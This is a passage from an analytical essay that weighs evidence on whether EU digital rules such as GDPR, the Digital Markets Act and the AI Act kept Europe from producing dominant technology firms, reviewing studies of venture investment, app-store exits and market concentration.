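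But the effect on a firm's growth depends on the cost relative to its whole business, and European firms usually rely more on European customers. Suppose a rule costs each firm 4 percent of its EU revenue. A European firm with 90 percent of its sales in the EU loses 3.6 percent of its total revenue (0.04 × 0.9), while an American firm with 25 percent of its sales there loses 1 percent.

That gap can grow. Suppose both firms start at the same size, would otherwise reinvest 20 percent of revenue each year, and gain one euro of yearly revenue for each euro reinvested. If their sales shares stay the same, the European firm grows by 16.4 percent a year and the American one by 19 percent, so after ten years the European firm is about a fifth smaller. It would still be a serious competitor in most industries, but that difference might be enough for it to lose in a market with strong network effects.

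Fixed costs add to the disadvantage. An American start-up can grow at home and pay the €1 million only when it enters Europe as a larger company, but a European start-up has to pay it from the beginning. This is the most plausible form of the "liberal home base" argument, and it applies to young firms much more than to established ones.

The handicap shrinks if foreign firms follow EU rules everywhere, since they then bear the cost on all their sales. Some seem to do this by choice. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that nearly half the companies citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. Fines can reverse the handicap. The AI Act's highest fines reach 7 percent of worldwide revenue, as Nagrath points out. For the American firm in the example, that is 28 percent of its EU revenue, compared with about 8 percent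 for the European firm.

### How rules could help dominant firms

A fixed cost that keeps small firms out also protects the large firms already in the market. Meyers and de Streel (2026) wrote *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* for a Brussels think tank whose supporters include Amazon and Microsoft. They warn that established firms may also shape rules to suit themselves, since the young firms most likely to disrupt them are in no position to lobby. Researchers have looked for this kind of protection after GDPR.

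Which company benefits from a costly rule depends on which one already leads the market. In search, such a rule would make Google's position in Europe safer, which fits the claim that regulation keeps European rivals small. But in a market that a European company leads, the same rule would help keep that company dominant. Other rules are meant to weaken the market leader, such as the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some of their functions to competitors.

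Strict rules might also create new leading firms. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that tough environmental rules can push firms to innovate. Later researchers split this claim, known as the Porter hypothesis, into three versions. In the narrow version, rules only redirect innovation; in the weak version, they prompt some innovation that would not otherwise have happened; and in the strong version, firms end up more productive despite the cost of complying. Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence for the narrow and weak versions but describe the strong one as more controversial. They say very few studies have examined whether any version applies to digital rules.

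A strict rule could produce a leading firm by giving local firms a head start on products that other countries later demand. That requires other countries to adopt similar rules, or buyers to prefer compliant products anyway. It also helps if local firms are already good at the work. Meyers and de Streel think European chemical and green technology companies benefited from strict rules that rewarded their existing strengths. The record is less encouraging for digital rules. Lawmakers hoped that GDPR would create a thriving European privacy technology industry, but it has not.

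### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms could leave Europe without a dominant firm, but each also has distinct consequences that researchers can look for without waiting for such a firm to appear.

| Mechanism | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost | Among firms with similar products, small ones suffer most, and exempting them removes the harm |
| Lost data or features | Products that rely on restricted data get worse even at large firms, while other products do not |
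| Delay | Products reach Europe unchanged but late, and the harm is greatest in fast-moving markets |
| Uncertainty | Activity recovers when regulators clarify a rule, even if they do not loosen it |
| Investors' expectations | Funding falls when lawmakers propose a rule, even for firms too small for it to cover |
| Dependence on European sales | Among firms of the same size, those that sell more of their output in Europe grow more slowly |
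| Protection of incumbents | Large firms gain customers or profit although the rule binds them too |
| Porter hypothesis (strong version) | Regulated firms become more productive than similar unregulated ones |

Uncertainty and expectations are the hardest to separate, because both can reduce investment before a rule takes effect. The best test is how investment responds to a ruling or guidance that confirms a strict reading of the law. Investment should recover if uncertainty was the problem, since firms then know what to do, but fall further if investors had been hoping for a lenient reading.

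## Comparing countries, dates and industries

A rule could have kept a European search engine small only if it was in force, or investors expected it, while search engines were still competing for the market. Bradford argues that most of the EU's digital rules came too late to have had this kind of effect.

Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. Bradford counts only two notable EU laws on the digital economy before 2010. The 1995 Data Protection Directive protected rights less strongly than GDPR, and the 2000 e-Commerce Directive shielded websites from liability for what their users posted, much as American law did. On this account, heavy regulation began in 2010, when the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation into Google. Europe had produced no company comparable to Google or Facebook in the more permissive years before then.

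Some critics of EU regulation accept a similar timeline. Nicklas Lundblad, who used to lead public policy work at Google's DeepMind, wrote for the Washington think tank CEPA that Europe "embraced digital" between 1995 and 2010.

If these dates are right, GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act cannot explain why Google and Facebook started in America, but the earlier laws might.

### How strict the early rules were

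Zarsky reviewed Bradford's article in 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. He called the argument from dates insightful but said it could be countered. He did not say how, but his earlier work and Chander's suggest several replies.

Chander considers the e-Commerce Directive much weaker than its American counterpart, which shielded sites from nearly all liability for users' wrongs outside intellectual property. The directive protected sites that hosted material but not search engines. It also let member states require sites to watch for illegal activity, and it allowed courts to issue injunctions more freely. Chander also counts a 2002 directive on electronic privacy, which Bradford leaves out. It required websites to tell users about cookies, the small files that track their browsing, and to let them opt out.

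European authorities did enforce the early privacy law. Sweden prosecuted Bodil Lindqvist for posting details about fellow churchgoers on a web page without asking them, including one woman's foot injury. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that this broke European privacy law, as Chander recounts. In 2010 an Italian court convicted Google executives of a privacy crime for taking too long to remove a video that mocked a disabled child. An appeal court overturned the convictions in 2012.

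These cases make the 1995 directive a plausible obstacle for a European Facebook but not for a European Google. Member states had until October 1998 to write the directive into national law, a month after Google was incorporated. Early search advertising also needed little personal data, because it depended mostly on the words a person had just typed.

A vague law may deter investors before any court applies it. Zarsky cites a 2014 ruling in which the Court of Justice used the 1995 directive to make Google remove links to old articles about proceedings to seize a man's property. An investor in 2004 could not have predicted that ruling but might have feared something like it. Zarsky says only that such uncertainty "possibly" made investors hesitate.

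The argument from dates also doesn't apply to general business rules, since copyright, bankruptcy and dismissal law are all older than Google. Copyright matters because a search engine has to copy web pages to index them. In 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, said Google's founders had told his government that British copyright law was less friendly to this than American law. It is disputed whether they said this, but Chander agrees that British law offered a search engine no promising defence.

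A regulation adopted after a region has fallen behind can still stop it from catching up. GDPR could not have prevented a European Google in 1998, but it might have weakened a European challenger in 2019. But by then any challenger faced network effects and economies of scale that late entrants cannot easily replicate, as Meyers and de Streel point out. GDPR therefore probably made little difference to whether a European rival emerged in search or social networking.

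A new market gives firms a new chance to become dominant. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, GDPR had applied for more than four years, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months earlier. The Act's duties took effect too late to explain why ChatGPT was American, but GDPR and investors' expectations of an AI law came early enough to be possible explanations.

*Europe has produced tech champions* (Green, 2026), a paper for the Centre for European Reform, reports that Europe's share of the market value of the world's technology, media and telecom companies fell from 30 percent in 2000 to 7 percent in 2024. If most of the fall came before 2010, it would support Bradford's argument, but figures for only two years cannot show when it happened.

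### Lightly and closely regulated countries

If light rules were enough to produce technology giants, other lightly regulated countries should have some. Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain since Brexit are possible tests. China and South Korea may be closely regulated countries that have large internet companies anyway. In the table, the entries on Japanese and South Korean rules come from Chander, and the one on China's early rules comes from Bradford.

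| Country | Digital rules | Large technology firms | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | National privacy law since 2000, usually requiring consent | Shopify | About 40 million people, and a neighbour that attracts its founders and engineers |
| Australia | National privacy law that exempts most small firms | Atlassian, Canva | Fewer than 30 million people |
| Japan | Privacy law since 2003, lighter on consent than Europe's; strict copyright law | Sony, Nintendo; Mixi in social networking at home | Language |
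| Britain since Brexit | Kept GDPR with modest changes; did not adopt the AI Act | Arm; DeepMind, which Google owns | Little time since it left |
| South Korea | Strict privacy law since 2001; strict copyright enforcement | Samsung; Naver and Daum at home | Language, which favours local services |
| China | Light rules for business until about 2020, alongside censorship; much stricter since | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Protection from foreign rivals |

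Japan is rich and has more than 120 million people, so it looks like the best comparison for Europe among the first four, but its rules were not light. Running a search engine's index on a server in Japan was probably illegal until 2010, so Google and Yahoo kept theirs abroad. In 2004 police arrested Isamu Kaneko, a University of Tokyo researcher, for distributing a file-sharing program that other people used to infringe copyright. A court convicted him in 2006, and the Supreme Court cleared him only in 2011.

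Japanese companies could also put their servers abroad, but this did not remove the legal risk. The founder of 2Channel, a popular bulletin board, paid a Californian company $20,000 a month to host it and still faced court judgments worth millions of dollars. Japan's experience therefore gives some support to Chander's case against strict copyright law, but it is little evidence of what a large country with light rules would achieve.

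Canada and Australia are so small that their lack of a giant firm is unsurprising, and both have national privacy laws. Britain left the EU's rules less than six years ago and has kept most of them. So none of the four is a large, rich country with clearly lighter digital rules than Europe's. Their records are evidence against the idea that somewhat lighter privacy law is enough to create a giant firm, but Chander never claimed this.

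South Korea is more informative. Its 2001 privacy law drew partly on a German law that implemented the EU's 1995 directive. Companies had to obtain consent and collect as little personal data as their service required, and violators risked prison. A mediation committee awarded damages in almost every case where it found a breach. Yet Naver, a search company, and Daum, a web portal, grew large at home, so strict privacy law does not make big domestic internet companies impossible. Neither company became a worldwide leader, however, and the law may have prevented that.

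Chander explains such companies by arguing that they can shelter behind American ones. If Korean or German authorities declared a local social network illegal, they would implicitly threaten Facebook too, which they may hesitate to do. This might explain how local firms survived, but not how Naver began. Naver started in 1999, when Google was a year old and could not have protected other companies. That was also two years before the privacy law, so the argument from dates applies to Korea too.

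China's internet giants support the regulatory explanation more than they undermine it. Bradford writes that China, like the United States, let its technology companies grow largely free of regulation until very recently. Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba, attributed its success to the lack of early internet regulation. But China also blocked Google and Facebook, so its companies did not have to beat them at home. Because China combined light regulation with protection from foreign rivals, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

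AI is a better test because China regulated it early. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register their systems and assess their security, yet Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. A country with strict AI rules can evidently get close to the frontier, at least when it has a huge protected home market, although China might have done even better without the rules.

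### Where European companies lead

Companies in the same European country share its courts, capital markets and universities. Comparing industries within Europe therefore removes some of the differences that spoil comparisons between countries.

ASML and SAP lead their markets despite European bankruptcy and dismissal law, so general business rules do not prevent European technology companies from leading in at least some industries. Green attributes ASML's success partly to buying the best parts from specialists, such as the German optics maker Zeiss, while its Japanese rival Nikon lost time developing technology in-house. Public research money and investment from the chipmakers Samsung, Intel and TSMC also helped. But Green draws these lessons only from successful companies, and some that failed may have done the same things.

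Digital rules hardly affect ASML, which sells machines to a few chipmakers and has little use for consumers' data. SAP's software handles plenty of personal data, but the company earns its money from licences and subscriptions rather than targeted advertising. A critic of privacy law can reasonably say that Europe leads where that law matters least, as one would expect if the law did serious harm.

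Two cases fit this pattern badly. Europe has no leader in cloud computing, although cloud companies mainly rent out computing power and do not need to exploit their customers' personal data. Spotify leads a consumer market in which such data is valuable. It is weaker evidence about liability for users' posts, because it licensed music from record companies instead of relying on uploads. The pattern also has another explanation. A chip-making machine works the same in every language, while a social network or online shop has to win over consumers country by country.

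Some European companies became leaders partly because of regulation. In the 1980s and 1990s, European governments and companies developed a single standard for mobile phones, GSM, and the EU required its use, while several standards competed in the United States. Nokia and Ericsson had helped to develop GSM, and they became world leaders in network equipment as other countries adopted the standard. Both Green and Meyers and de Streel partly credit the standard for their success. But a rule that creates one large market for a product is very different from one that restricts the use of data, so GSM's success is weak evidence in favor of GDPR.

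In chemicals, where Meyers and de Streel also credit strict rules, the EU's safety law REACH raised costs but arguably helped European producers distinguish their products from cheaper Chinese ones. Carbon pricing encouraged innovation because companies could switch to alternatives such as renewable energy, but China now dominates many green technologies. In the digital economy, American companies lead in the privacy technology that GDPR was supposed to encourage, and many of the biggest beneficiaries of the Digital Markets Act are also American. Strict rules can evidently create demand for a product without making European companies its main suppliers.

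Results also differ between member states that share the same EU rules. Green finds Europe's technology leaders concentrated in countries such as Estonia, Sweden and the Netherlands. EU rules alone cannot explain why these countries do better than the rest. National rules might explain it, since research Green cites suggests these countries add fewer requirements of their own when they implement EU law.

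### Whether missing giants lead to strict rules

Strict rules and an absence of dominant firms could also occur together because the absence leads to the rules (reverse causation). A country without large technology companies has few domestic firms to lobby against strict rules, and its politicians risk fewer jobs and less tax revenue by passing them.

Suppose that rules have no effect on companies and that five of ten regions have a dominant firm. Strict rules are adopted by one of those five regions and by four of the five without a dominant firm. Four of the five strictly regulated regions then lack a dominant firm, compared with one of the five lightly regulated ones, so the rules would look very harmful even though they had no effect.

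Some evidence suggests that domestic companies influence the rules in this way. Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent more than $55 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2021, up from $34 million in 2020, according to Bradford. Bills to restrain them failed in Congress, though Bradford also blames partisan gridlock and a faith in free markets.

Chander describes a more specific case. Netflix linked its service to Facebook in 44 of the 45 countries where it operated. The exception was the United States, where a 1988 law banned companies from revealing a customer's video rentals without getting permission each time. Damages started at $2,500 per violation, so one violation for each of its roughly 20 million American subscribers could have cost Netflix $50 billion. The companies lobbied, and Congress changed the law to let customers give permission up to two years in advance.

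American companies lobbied hard in Brussels too, but the European Parliament passed the Digital Markets Act by 588 votes to 11. This may be because the companies were foreign. Bradford's explanation is that Europeans trust the state more and widely support digital regulation.

Domestic companies may matter in Europe as well. In November 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French company founded that year, was also pressing for lighter rules. Having a promising domestic company changed some governments' positions, but the final Act kept binding duties.

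A lack of dominant firms can also lead to regulation without any change in lobbying. Lundblad, in the CEPA article, says Europe turned to regulation around 2010 because it had "lost confidence" in its ability to innovate, but he offers no data. Meyers and de Streel describe a more concrete motive, saying that some European policymakers now want to use regulation to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers of cloud computing, AI and chips. That motive would be much weaker if the leading suppliers were European.

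All of this is only suggestive. A proper test would follow many countries over decades and record whether rules tightened before or after domestic companies fell behind. Reverse causation cannot explain Europe's earliest privacy laws, since Sweden passed a national data protection law in 1973 and the EU adopted its data protection directive three years before Google existed. It is a more plausible explanation for the Digital Markets Act and parts of the AI Act, which came after American companies had taken the lead. Early rules may have slightly reduced the chance of a European giant, and the absence of one may have made later rules easier to pass.

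## Studies of GDPR's effect on investment and new products

Economists have studied GDPR more closely than other digital rules because it comes closer to an experiment. The dates of its passage (April 2016) and application (May 2018) are known. It affected enough start-ups and apps for researchers to count what happened to them. Many firms outside Europe have no European customers and did not have to comply, so researchers can compare them with firms that did.

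*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) explains why that comparison group is imperfect. GDPR also binds foreign firms that serve Europeans, and some international companies applied their new privacy practices worldwide because running one system was cheaper than running two. If GDPR hurt the comparison group as well, the comparison understates its effect. Researchers also cannot compare countries that adopted GDPR early with those that adopted it late, because it started in every EU country on the same day.

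### Venture capital deals

In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) summarise their research on technology deals from 2014 to 2019 recorded in the commercial databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert. Using difference-in-differences, they found that EU ventures closed 26.1 percent fewer deals a month after May 2018, relative to American ventures. The fall was similarly large relative to ventures in other countries, including Canada, Israel and Japan, so an American boom alone probably does not explain the result.

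Young companies that sell to consumers lost the most. First funding rounds fell by 22.7 percent for consumer-facing ventures and 12.4 percent for those that sell to businesses. One would expect a privacy law to affect consumer companies more, since they usually hold more personal data.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021) reports much smaller effects between the law's passage and its application than after it applied. Investors had two years to read the law before they pulled back, so if they had simply expected compliance to be expensive, they should have reacted sooner. Uncertainty explains this timing better, because many start-ups depend on the platforms of companies such as Apple, Facebook and Google, which announced how they would comply only around May 2018.

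People often misreport the 26 percent figure. The headline *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a fall in investment, but Jia, Jin and Wagman estimated a fall in the number of deals relative to the United States. Venture capital investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so the estimate means it would have grown faster without GDPR.

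Estimates of the fall in money invested have varied far more than estimates of the fall in the number of deals. ITIF's *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018) reported a fall of more than 50 percent, citing the first version of the research, which had less than six months of data after May 2018. In 2021 the trade publication AdExchanger put the fall at 36 percent in *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*. A 2025 paper by a team that included the same economists found a fall of 13 percent for deals led by American investors. These figures do not all measure the same thing, but they differ too much for anyone to be confident about the amount. About a third of the deals in the 2025 paper's data have no recorded amount.

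### Which investors pulled back

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers 97,717 deals in the United States and 24 European countries, including Britain, where GDPR still applied at the time. After May 2018, the number of European deals with an American lead investor fell by 21 percent relative to American deals with a European lead investor. For European deals with a European lead investor, the estimated fall was 13 percent, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Jia, Jin and colleagues calculate that Europe lost about $1.6 billion a year in deals involving American investors.

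American investors pulled back most from the ventures that GDPR should affect most. They led about 25 percent fewer deals in data-related ventures and 15 percent fewer in others. They also pulled back more from companies that had never raised money than from those they had already backed.

The effect weakened over time. The number of deals with American investors was down by as much as 26 percent in the first ten months, but by only about 15 percent at the end of 2019, when the data stop. American investors partly adapted by joining rounds that European investors led. These data don't show whether the remaining gap closed later.

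A chart in *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper, shows European investors' deals in European ventures falling from about 300 a month in 2014 to about 100 by the end of the period. Their deals in American ventures also fell, from about 500 to 360. GDPR gives a European fund little reason to avoid a start-up in Texas unless that start-up depends on European customers, so these investors were probably also cutting back for some other reason, such as a shortage of money or a preference for fewer, larger deals.

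A general retreat by European investors would make GDPR look more harmful than it was, because European ventures depend on those investors more than American ventures do. In the 2025 data, European investors led about 77 percent of the deals in European ventures and 22 percent of those in American ones. If they had cut their deals by a fifth everywhere, European ventures would have lost about 15 percent of their deals and American ventures about 4 percent. A simple comparison of the two regions would show a gap of 11 percentage points even if GDPR had no effect. Part of the 26.1 percent estimate may come from such a retreat.

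Comparing the same investors' deals in Europe and America avoids the problem. Deals with only European investors fell by about 9 percent more in Europe than in America, and deals with only American investors fell by about 19 percent more.

The larger gap among American investors may exaggerate Europe's loss. Their deals at home rose from about 200 a month to 350, while their European deals fell from about 80 to 50. Anything that made American start-ups more attractive after May 2018 would have widened the gap. Diverted deals also count twice in a difference-in-differences estimate, because moving one deal from Berlin to Boston subtracts one from Europe and adds one to America.

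A revised version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), uses a stricter method called triple difference, which also compares industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that do not. Suppose that deals fell by 30 percent in Europe's data-heavy industries and by 10 percent in its other industries, while in America they fell by 5 percent and 0 percent. The estimated effect, in percentage points, is

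(−30 − (−10)) − (−5 − 0) = −15.

This method compares industries with each other, so trouble that hits all European industries equally cancels out. Using it, the authors found a relative fall of 19.2 percent in funding rounds that had American investors and no European ones. This is better evidence that GDPR mattered, but because the result is relative and covers only one kind of deal, it does not show how much total investment fell.

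The remaining risk is that a shock hit data-heavy industries in only one of the two regions, as happened when American investment in AI accelerated from 2018 and more than doubled by 2020 while Europe's stagnated. The April 2025 version of the paper counted AI ventures as data-related. If the revised version classifies them similarly, part of the 19.2 percent may reflect an American AI boom. GDPR may be one reason Europe missed that boom, but probably not the only one.

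### Apps on Google Play

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had about 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. GDPR took effect in the second quarter of 2018, and 600,000 apps disappeared that quarter, compared with about 100,000 in a typical quarter before.

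New apps were harder to count because the researchers found them through Google's suggestions of similar apps, often months after launch. An app from 2019 therefore had less time to turn up than one from 2017. To avoid mistaking this delay for a fall in entry, the researchers compared only apps they had found within the same number of quarters after launch. By this measure, entry fell by 47.2 percent after GDPR.

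The authors largely agree that the apps that exited were trivial. Those apps accounted for only about 3 percent of all use, so users lost little when they disappeared. The authors worry more about apps that never appeared, because developers can rarely tell in advance which will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44 percent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 percent. If GDPR caused the fall in entry, it prevented successful apps at almost the same rate as unsuccessful ones.

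To estimate the long-run loss, the authors built a structural model, a set of equations for how users choose apps. They inferred the appeal of each app available in 2017 from how much people used it. They then removed 47.2 percent of the apps at random, let users switch to those that remained, and calculated how much worse off they were. Across 500 random removals, users lost an average of 32 percent of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

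That figure rests on the assumption that developers have no idea which apps will succeed. Successful apps fell slightly less than entry as a whole, so developers probably have some idea, and allowing for this reduces the loss to 17.5 percent. If apps are also much easier to substitute for one another than estimated, the loss is smaller still. All of these figures are long-run projections, not losses observed in 2019. They describe a store in which every app from before GDPR has gone, which would take years.

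The authors also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. GDPR therefore caused some exits and prevented some launches. But the survey results aren't enough to confirm that GDPR removed a third of all apps, because a developer who removed one app may have kept several others. The survey also missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the harm.

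### Did Google remove the apps?

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected in the month the paper appeared that Google may have removed many of the apps itself. They argue that in 2018, ten years after the store opened, Google began its first large clean-up of outdated apps, and that it was also getting better at detecting copies and other low-quality apps.

Daily counts support them. On 29 March, eight weeks before GDPR applied, the store lost 116,654 apps. It lost another half a million by the end of April, then held steady for about a month. A further 750,000 disappeared between 19 May and October. Nearly half of the fall therefore came before GDPR applied. Janßen and colleagues' quarterly data could not show the pause, because April and June are in the same quarter.

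Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's warning in early 2017 to apps without a privacy policy and its stricter reviews in late 2019, and concluded that neither matched the date of the exits. But they did not discuss the clean-up of outdated apps, which the Oxford researchers trace to an announcement in December 2017.

The authors also argue that the pattern of exits suggests GDPR caused them. About 30 percent of apps that asked for sensitive data disappeared within a quarter, compared with 16 percent of those that did not, and the apps that disappeared had received fewer updates. Developers may have decided that compliance was not worth the cost. But a clean-up by Google could also explain both facts, because it was removing outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

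Apple's app store is a useful comparison because Google had no control over it. The number of apps there did not change between the first and second quarters of 2018, then fell by about 10 percent over the following quarters, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016. This is evidence against GDPR being the main cause of the mass exit from Google Play.

Janßen and colleagues found that by late 2018 the entry of new apps had fallen by about half on both Google's and Apple's stores. The fall on Apple's store is their best answer to the critics, because Google's clean-up cannot explain it. However, entry was already falling on both stores before GDPR applied. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues believe, but the market may also have been maturing.

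A comparison group could help decide between these explanations, but the authors could not find one. In the year after GDPR, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six places outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 38 to 50 percent. An ordinary difference-in-differences would therefore find little or no effect, but the authors argue that GDPR affected apps everywhere.

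That is possible, but Europe accounted for less than 18 percent of Google Play's revenue in 2018. A Japanese developer who wanted to avoid GDPR could have withdrawn an app from Europe and kept selling it elsewhere. Yet the authors found that apps missing from the German version of the store were also missing from its versions for non-EU countries. Removal by Google explains this more easily. GDPR probably caused only a minority of the exits. Its effect on entry may have been substantial but is hard to separate from other trends.

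### Newer evidence on innovation

Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reviewed the research and expected to find modest effects at most. They accept the Oxford critique of the app study and say the falls in venture capital would be worrying "if confirmed". They also reject an estimate that GDPR raised the cost of data by 20 percent, a figure Draghi has also used. The estimate came from European firms' slower growth in cloud use. But the gap was largest among manufacturers, which probably use less personal data than software companies, and the American AI boom could explain much of it.

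Even so, they conclude that GDPR has significantly harmed innovation. They rely partly on surveys by Bitkom, a German association of digital companies. In 2019, 14 percent of firms said that GDPR had made innovation projects fail or stopped firms from attempting them. In every survey from 2020 to 2024, the figure was between 56 and 100 percent. The rise may mean that the effects took time to appear, but a result of 100 percent is hard to take literally. The surveys also don't measure how valuable the abandoned projects were.

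Better evidence comes from Blind, Niebel and Rammer, who analysed data on German firms up to 2020. They found that innovation did not fall overall, but its kind changed. Sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9 percent, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 percent. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that some of the products new only to the firm were old ones altered to comply with GDPR. Dominant firms often start with something new to the market, so the change matters for Europe's chances of producing one even though total innovation did not fall. But the change was small, and nobody has shown that it lasted.

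### From deals and apps to dominant firms

These researchers counted deals, new apps and exits, mostly within two years of May 2018, rather than dominant firms. The app study's highest threshold for success was 100,000 installations, which about one new app in twenty reaches within a year, whereas Google and Facebook have billions of users. The estimated fall was smaller for more successful apps, but this does not show what happened to the few that might have become dominant.

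The app study also provides little evidence about Europe's position relative to other regions. European developers' apps disappeared about as often as those of developers elsewhere. If GDPR was responsible, it hurt developers around the world about equally, which would not explain why the leading firms are American rather than European. The venture capital studies are more relevant because they found that European companies lost ground to American ones, but they do not show how much this reduced Europe's chance of producing a dominant firm.

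## Studies of GDPR's effect on concentration, and how far the findings carry

A privacy law can change who leads a market even if it does not reduce the number of new companies. Large firms may comply more easily, and their customers may consider them the safer choice. Researchers have tested this mainly among technology companies that provide services to websites.

### Website technology vendors

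When someone opens a news site, the browser usually contacts several other companies. These vendors place advertisements, count visitors, host videos or let readers share articles. Many receive personal data, so under GDPR each one adds to the site's legal risk.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded these contacts on more than 27,000 popular websites. Their software opened each homepage as a French visitor would, 14 times between late May and early December 2018. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before GDPR applied and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15 percent. Three quarters of the fall came within about two days of the deadline, so a cause other than GDPR is unlikely.

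Websites mostly dropped smaller vendors. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000, rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Google's share of all links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent, and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by about 6 percent, so the overall increase came from these two companies.

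An index of 171 is equivalent to a market of 58 equal firms, but it makes the market look more competitive than it is. The calculation pools advertising platforms with video hosts and visitor counters, which do not compete with each other, and it treats each Google product as a separate vendor. Counted as one vendor, Google would contribute 829 points before GDPR (28.8²) and 1,018 after. In visitor measurement alone, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355.

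Google and Facebook gained market share even though fewer websites used them, because the market as a whole shrank even more. Google Analytics, which counts visitors, fell from 78.3 to 72.0 percent of the websites, and Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent.

Websites seem to have preferred large vendors, perhaps because they offered better products or seemed legally safer. There is less support for the theory that large vendors benefited because people more readily consent to companies they know. Concentration rose by 16.5 percent even on sites without a known consent tool, compared with 19.8 percent on sites with one, and few sites showed visitors a list of vendors.

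The effect had faded by the end of 2018, when the number of vendors and the overall index were back to about where they had started. Among the four largest categories of vendor, only advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still clearly more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided they could safely bring vendors back. But vendor use had grown by 6 percent in the year before GDPR, and similar growth afterwards could have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues had no control group to tell these explanations apart.

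In a later review, Johnson reports that vendor use again fell and concentration again rose around two events after May 2018, one of them the French regulator's April 2021 deadline for websites. This makes it less likely that the original result was a coincidence and suggests that the effect depends on whether websites expect enforcement.

### Trackers in mobile apps

In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) compared about a million Android apps from the British app store in 2017 with another million from early 2020, when EU law still applied in Britain. They searched each app's code for the web addresses of companies that track users. The median app contained trackers from five companies in both years, and concentration hardly changed. The table gives both studies' results on the 10,000-point scale.

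| Market | Period | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All website vendors | First week after GDPR | 146 | 171 |
| All website vendors | To the end of 2018 | 145 | 146 |
| Website advertising vendors | First week after GDPR | 348 | 436 |
| Website advertising vendors | To the end of 2018 | 345 | 367 |
| App trackers, counting all apps equally | 2017 to 2020 | 1,120 | 1,150 |
| App trackers, weighting apps by installations | 2017 to 2020 | 710 | 670 |

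These findings are compatible. Kollnig and colleagues had no data between 2017 and 2020, so they would have missed a rise that began and reversed in 2018. About a quarter of the 2020 apps had also received no update since GDPR began to apply, so they could not have changed in response to it.

The methods differ too. The website software recorded which vendors a browser actually contacted, while a search of an app's code can find trackers that never run. Johnson and colleagues followed the same websites over time, but only a third of the 2017 apps were still in the store in 2020, so the app comparison mixes changes within apps with changes in which apps existed.

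Kollnig and colleagues also recorded where the tracking companies were based, which is more relevant than concentration to why Europe lacks dominant firms. The share of apps with a tracker from an American company rose from 88 to 91 percent, while the share with a German one fell from 4.0 to 2.4 percent. Kollnig and colleagues see this as support for the claim that GDPR helps firms outside the EU, though they say their data cannot show whether GDPR caused any of the changes. Israeli trackers also declined about as much as German ones, so the German companies may not have lost ground because they were European.

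### Profits and web traffic

If compliance is harder for small firms, the difficulty should also show up in their profits and visitor numbers. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries between 2011 and 2020. They measured exposure to GDPR by the share of consumer sales that each country's industries made in the EU. Among technology firms, greater exposure went with a 2.1 percent fall in profits after GDPR but no change in sales. GDPR therefore seems to have raised these firms' costs without driving away their customers. The effect on profits faded after a year and fell mostly on smaller firms.

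Frey and Presidente left EU firms out of the sample to separate GDPR's effect from other changes in the European economy. So their result covers foreign companies that sell to Europeans and can't show whether European companies suffered more. The estimate also seems to depend heavily on the sample. According to Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, an earlier paper by the two economists and Chinchih Chen covered 61 countries and found that profits fell by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent.

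Koski and Valmari compared nearly 267,000 firms in the EU and the United States up to 2018, as Johnson recounts. Profit margins fell by 1.9 percent in Europe's data-intensive industries, but there was no clear effect across all industries.

Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, tracked visits to 6,387 websites from July 2017 to December 2019. They used a form of synthetic control, building a comparison for each website from five sites in the same industry and counting only visits by people outside the EU to sites outside the EU, which GDPR did not cover. The average website had 4.88 percent fewer weekly visits over the first 3 months than it would have had without GDPR, and 10.02 percent fewer over the first 18 months.

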